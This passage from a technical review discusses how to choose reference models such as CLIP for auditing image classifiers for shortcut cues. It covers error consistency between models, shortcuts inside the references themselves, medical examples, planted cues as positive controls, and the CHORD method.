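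Nearly every design in the table uses audit images from the collection the classifier was trained on, where the cue and the label occur together. The images are the only part of the design an auditor can change without training or replacing a model.

An audit can also share training data with the classifier even when its reference model was trained separately. CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, but ConceptScope's dictionary and Text-To-Concept's map both come from ImageNet photographs.

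### Representing a cue and relying on it

A reference model used as a measuring instrument can detect only the cues it represents. One used as a counterpart must not rely on the cue being audited, because if it did, its accuracy would rise and fall with the cue just as the audited classifier's does. A model can represent a cue without relying on it, so one model can meet both requirements, but a change in training tends to affect both representation and reliance. For example, a network trained on X-rays from a hospital that uses no metal tokens won't rely on the tokens, and it probably won't represent them either.

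Suppose the audited classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds. What the auditor sees depends on the reference and on its job:

| The reference | As an instrument | As a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Represents water and relies on it | Sorting by "water" reveals the accuracy gap | Both models do worse on land, so the land pictures look hard |
| Represents water but does not rely on it | Sorting by "water" reveals the accuracy gap | Only the audited classifier does worse on land |
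| Lacks water and does not rely on it | No concept explains the errors | Only the audited classifier fails on some pictures, for no visible reason |
| Lacks water but relies on it | Impossible | Impossible |

On the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP both represents water and relies on it. ConceptScope could sort the backgrounds with an F1 of 0.78 using CLIP's features, but CLIP's own accuracy on waterbirds was 18 points lower on land than on water. CLIP can therefore help detect this cue, but it is a poor model to compare the audited classifier against. OSCAR's balanced model for CelebA also represents gender, since a linear classifier could predict gender from its features almost perfectly, but it appears to rely on gender less than the audited classifier does, because its worst-group accuracy was far higher.

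A reference model that lacks the cue can still help if it is used as a counterpart. The auditor gets a set of pictures on which only the audited classifier fails, and can look through them for a common property. If the reference model is used as an instrument, the same gap leaves the auditor with nothing to follow up.

A reference model cannot rely on a cue it does not represent, because its output cannot depend on information that none of its activations carry. It can seem to do so, though, when the auditor looks for the cue in a dictionary of concepts rather than in the model itself. If a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP has no usable entry for water, the auditor may conclude that CLIP lacks the concept even though CLIP's classifications depend on it. CLIP then fails on the same pictures as the audited classifier, and the dictionary does not reveal the cue.

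### When two references miss the same shortcut

An auditor who worries about one reference's blind spots can add another reference. Let $p$ be the probability that a reference misses a shortcut, and suppose it is the same for both. Count a miss as 1 and a detection as 0, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two references' misses. Each has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so their covariance is $r\,p(1-p)$, and

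$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p) .$$

If each reference misses a shortcut with probability $p = 0.2$, both miss 4% of shortcuts when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reference misses 60% of the shortcuts that the first misses, so adding it lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points, half the 16-point reduction from an independent reference.

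No study seems to have measured $r$ for missed shortcuts. The nearest figures describe errors on ordinary test questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families, with models in the same family sharing training data and architecture. On about 20,000 questions about pictures, the average correlation between two models' accuracy was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. If the correlations were the same for missed shortcuts, two references with $p = 0.2$ would both miss about 15% of shortcuts if they came from the same family and about 12% if they came from different families. The correlations may differ, because a question that is hard for every model raises the correlation even if the models share no shortcut.

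In an analysis of the full set of correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the best single model was right and the majority was wrong, which is a reason not to take a vote among references. A vote could discard a concept that only one reference flags, and checking that concept takes little work if the auditor later tests every candidate by changing the image.

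### How much vision models' errors overlap

For image classifiers, the usual measure of overlap is error consistency. Write $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ for the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Two models that are each 70% accurate would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of images. With a $\kappa$ of 0.7, they do so on about 87%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied $\kappa$ to sixteen ImageNet networks and found very high consistency, even between different architecture families.

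Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and changed one setting at a time, including the architecture, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and order of the data. They also trained networks on non-overlapping samples of the data. Consistency with the original network stayed near 0.7 whatever they changed. Replacing the architecture had about the same effect as allowing random variation in the hardware's arithmetic.

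Meding and colleagues attribute the consistency between models to the images. All 13 networks correctly classified the same 48.2% of the validation images, and all misclassified another 14.3%. The pattern was similar for 11 very different models, including CLIP. When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which almost all models gave the same result, consistency fell to around zero for many pairs of models.

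Part of that fall comes from the selection. With only two models, removing the images on which they match would leave only disagreements, and with 11 or 13 models the effect is weaker but still present. It is also unclear why every network fails on some images. In 81% of cases, people could tell which of two images the networks would get wrong, which suggests that many are visibly hard. But an image can look hard because the object is in an unusual place, and if every network had learned the usual place as a shortcut, they would all fail on that image.

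*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) suggests that flexible models trained on the same dataset find the same shortcuts. If so, changing the dataset should reduce consistency between models more than changing the architecture. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was less consistent with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version with altered textures, than with a different convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The difference was small on silhouettes.

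This result is consistent with the finding that non-overlapping samples made no difference, because two samples of ImageNet contain the same spurious correlations, while Stylized-ImageNet weakens one of them, the link between texture and label. An auditor therefore needs a reference model trained on data with different correlations, rather than on a second random sample from the same source.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found a similar result in a larger comparison of 82 models, *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They counted the images that only one model of a pair classified correctly. Most comparisons used models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so differences in quality had little effect on the count. The count was lowest when the models differed in initialisation, and rose progressively when they differed in settings, architecture, objective and dataset. CLIP was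 more confident than a ResNet-50 on human-made objects but less confident on nature.

The order gives limited information about which change matters, because each step tends to include the earlier changes. The models trained on separate datasets often had a different objective too, and only two models differed in their objective alone. The comparison supports choosing CLIP over another ImageNet classifier as a reference, but doesn't show whether the advantage comes from CLIP's data or its objective.

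Generative models may offer another source of independence. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used image generators such as Imagen to classify images. On images with conflicting cues, ordinary classifiers made similar errors, while the generators' errors were closer to people's. A generator could therefore be a useful reference model, although nobody appears to have tried one in this kind of audit.

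### Concepts that recur across models

Similar errors do not show that two models represent the same things, and representation is what matters for an instrument. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined representations directly. The researchers ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through 162 vision models and recorded how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They then used a form of NMF to reduce each model's similarities to 50 dimensions, which gave 8,100 dimensions across all the models. Each dimension assigns every photograph a non-negative value, much as a concept does.

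To measure how widely each dimension recurs, the dimensions of each pair of models were matched one to one. A dimension's score is its average squared cosine similarity with its matches, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of the achievable score.

People then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 sampled dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80% reflected a kind of object or idea, with or without a shared appearance. The interpretable dimensions specific to a few models mostly reflected low-level properties such as colour and texture.

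An auditor can expect almost any large reference model to have concepts for common objects. It is less certain that the model will have concepts for textures, tints or scanner marks, and shortcuts are often features of this kind. The photographs in the study mostly show single objects, so the study provides little evidence about backgrounds.

Dimensions that few models shared contributed as much to a model's similarities as widely shared ones. In the universal sparse autoencoder, by contrast, the most important entries were also the most widely shared, but that method favours shared concepts during training and measures importance differently. If the newer result holds more generally, an auditor who looks only at common concepts will miss a substantial part of what a model represents.

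Mahner and colleagues report that none of architecture, objective or training data explains how universal a model's dimensions are. Most of the comparisons of objectives and datasets used only 9 to 12 models each, so they could have missed real effects. Among 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, the task had a large effect. The universality score also measures how typical a model is of the whole collection, and two equally typical models could still have different blind spots.

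### Shortcuts inside likely references

CLIP and other models trained without class labels can have shortcuts of their own. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues examined four such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), using BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for pairs of images. BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image, to show why a model places the images close together.

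CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because both had a text logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered copies of the same picture, responded to the trucks instead. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these responses more to how the models learn than to their data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from random crops, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough to match two crops. Text and faces help CLIP identify the right caption.

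To measure the consequences, they trained linear classifiers on each model's features and tested them on images where the cue no longer helped. The table gives accuracy in percent. The supervised network had the same architecture but learned from labels.

| Features from | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
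| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, since the supervised network also lost two points on them. The result for CLIP and logos is clearer because the trucks stayed the same. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text raised accuracy with logos to 85.0%.

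In this case the reference model relies on a shortcut that the audited classifier may not use. If the auditor compares the audited classifier with a CLIP-based one, the CLIP-based classifier would do badly on trucks with logos while a sound classifier did well, and the auditor could misread the difference. If the auditor instead uses CLIP to identify concepts, it might place lettering and trucks in the same dictionary entry.

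Medical audits face a greater risk of shared shortcuts because there are fewer suitable reference models. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images. It reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. But PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on them, and on the more varied of two sources, the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 scans without COVID-19 (40%, with a plausible range of about 20% to 60%). An auditor who used PubMedCLIP as the reference for another classifier that uses such text would probably find little difference between the two models.

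Large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, could also serve as references. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model to audit such models in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Their method adapts TCAV by using CLIP's scores in place of the example pictures an analyst would collect for each concept. This lets them test thousands of words, including the 20,000 most common in English, for their effect on the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". They repeat the test with resampled images and keep the words whose effect reliably differs from zero.

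For a model asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts. The images that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Wires are a sign that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. If an X-ray classifier had also learned to rely on wires, this model would be a poor reference for auditing it, because both would call patients with wires abnormal.

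The evidence for wiring is a ranking and a set of top images, with no reported test that adds or removes wires. The evidence on skin lesions is stronger because it includes such a test. Janizek and colleagues pasted blue and purple pen marks, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, onto pictures of plain skin. The marks raised the predicted probability of cancer in the settings where the ranking had suggested they would.

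CLIP registered the marks as "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a kind of bleeding under the skin, and the researchers recognised them only from the top images. A reference model can therefore detect a cue that it has no suitable name for, but somebody has to look at the images to identify it. The auditor should also check which image encoder the multimodal model uses. If it is another CLIP model, both may miss a cue that CLIP cannot detect.

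### References trained on separate data

Choosing a reference with different training data is the simplest remedy, and the error comparisons support it. However, different data does not remove correlations that exist in the world. Waterbirds appear near water in any representative collection of photographs, so every reference could learn that link. Nor does different data remove a bias that comes from the training objective, such as one from CLIP's use of text.

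Changing only the source of web data may do little to make a reference model more independent. Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different web-scale datasets, and their universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. This shows that the models were about equally typical, but not that they have the same blind spots. It is still a reason for an auditor to pair CLIP with DINOv2 rather than with another version of CLIP. Retraining a counterpart with a new random seed provides even less independence, since the data stays the same.

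### Planted shortcuts as positive controls

An auditor can estimate how often a reference model fails to reveal shortcuts by planting some. The auditor adds a known cue to part of one class's training images, trains a copy of the classifier on them, confirms that the copy relies on the cue, and then runs the audit without using that knowledge. If the audit does not report the cue, then finding no shortcuts in the real classifier is only weak evidence that it has none.

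With several planted cues, the auditor can also estimate the correlation between two references' misses. Suppose each reference misses 4 of 20 cues and both miss the same 3. Then $p$ is 0.2, the joint miss rate is 0.15, and

$$r = \frac{0.15 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69 .$$

Twenty cues allow only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 4 in 20 runs from about 6% to 44%, and the correlation is even less certain.

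Janizek and colleagues used artificial images for a similar purpose. They fine-tuned a multimodal model on simple shapes in which properties such as colour predicted the answer, then compared their method's scores with the effect of changing the property. The scores correlated well with that effect for six of eight pairs of properties. The method failed for left against right and top against bottom, so it would be poorly suited to finding a cue defined by its position.

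They then made one property misleading by correlating it with one answer in training and the other in the audit images. Their method got the direction of the property's effect right in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates CLIP's concept scores with the model's answers. Both methods worked when the training and audit images had the same correlations. A planted cue is therefore a better control if the auditor also varies how strongly it correlates with the label in the audit images.

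Planted cues tend to be more obvious than real ones, so an audit that finds a planted pink square could still miss a change in the grain of an X-ray. Auditors can also plant only the cues they can imagine.

### CHORD: several references propose, the audited model tests

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several reference models in a method called CHORD. CHORD is designed to repair a biased classifier, but its first steps amount to an audit. It uses each reference model to find a candidate split of the images, and uses the audited model's features to determine whether that split matters.

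Within each model, CHORD computes the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of every class $k$. For an image with features $z_i$ and label $y_i$, it then calculates

$$d_i = \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 - \min_{u \neq y_i} \lVert z_i - \mu_u \rVert^2 .$$

If $d_i$ is positive, the image is closer to another class's average than to its own, and CHORD counts it as an outlier. For example, if the features of a blond man's image are at a squared distance of 9 from the "blond" average and 4 from the "not blond" average, its $d_i$ is 5. CHORD passes only the list of outliers from a reference model to the audited model, so it doesn't need to translate features or name concepts.

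To test a list, CHORD rescales the audited model's features so that the outliers and the other images of each class move towards a common average. If the split between them reflects a cue that led the model to misclassify images, the model should now classify some of its own outliers correctly. CHORD gives these images extra weight when it retrains the final layer.

On CelebA, the audited ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. CHORD raised it to 84.3% using only that model's own features, and to 89.1% with six references and no group labels. When Li and colleagues replaced all six references' lists with random ones of the same size, worst-group accuracy was 75.3%, so the references contributed real information. Random lists also did worse than no references, so the test in the audited model doesn't fully protect against bad proposals. The test does help, though. With a single random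 list in place of CLIP's, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% with the test and 77.1% without it.

CHORD yields groups of images rather than named cues, so an auditor still has to work out what the images have in common. It considers only images that are outliers in the audited model, so none will stand out if every image in a class has the cue. All the reference models also receive the same images, which limits how independent their proposals can be.

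CHORD's experiments come closest to changing only the reference model. Adding one reference to the audited model's own features raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.3% to between 86.3% (Barlow Twins) and 87.8% (SimCLR), depending on the reference. CLIP, which learned from captions and web images, reached 86.8%. Removing SwAV, another model trained without labels, from the full set of references made no real difference. These results don't suggest that the least similar reference helps most, but they come from one dataset and measure repair rather than detection.

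No study seems to have varied the reference model's independence directly and counted the shortcuts that the audit misses. Such a study would apply one audit method to one classifier with many planted cues. The researchers would change the reference's training data, labels, objective, architecture or initialisation one at a time, and repeat the comparison on audit images with and without the bias. They would also need to record whether each reference represents a missed cue, because the remedy for a reference that relies on the cue differs from the remedy for one that lacks it.
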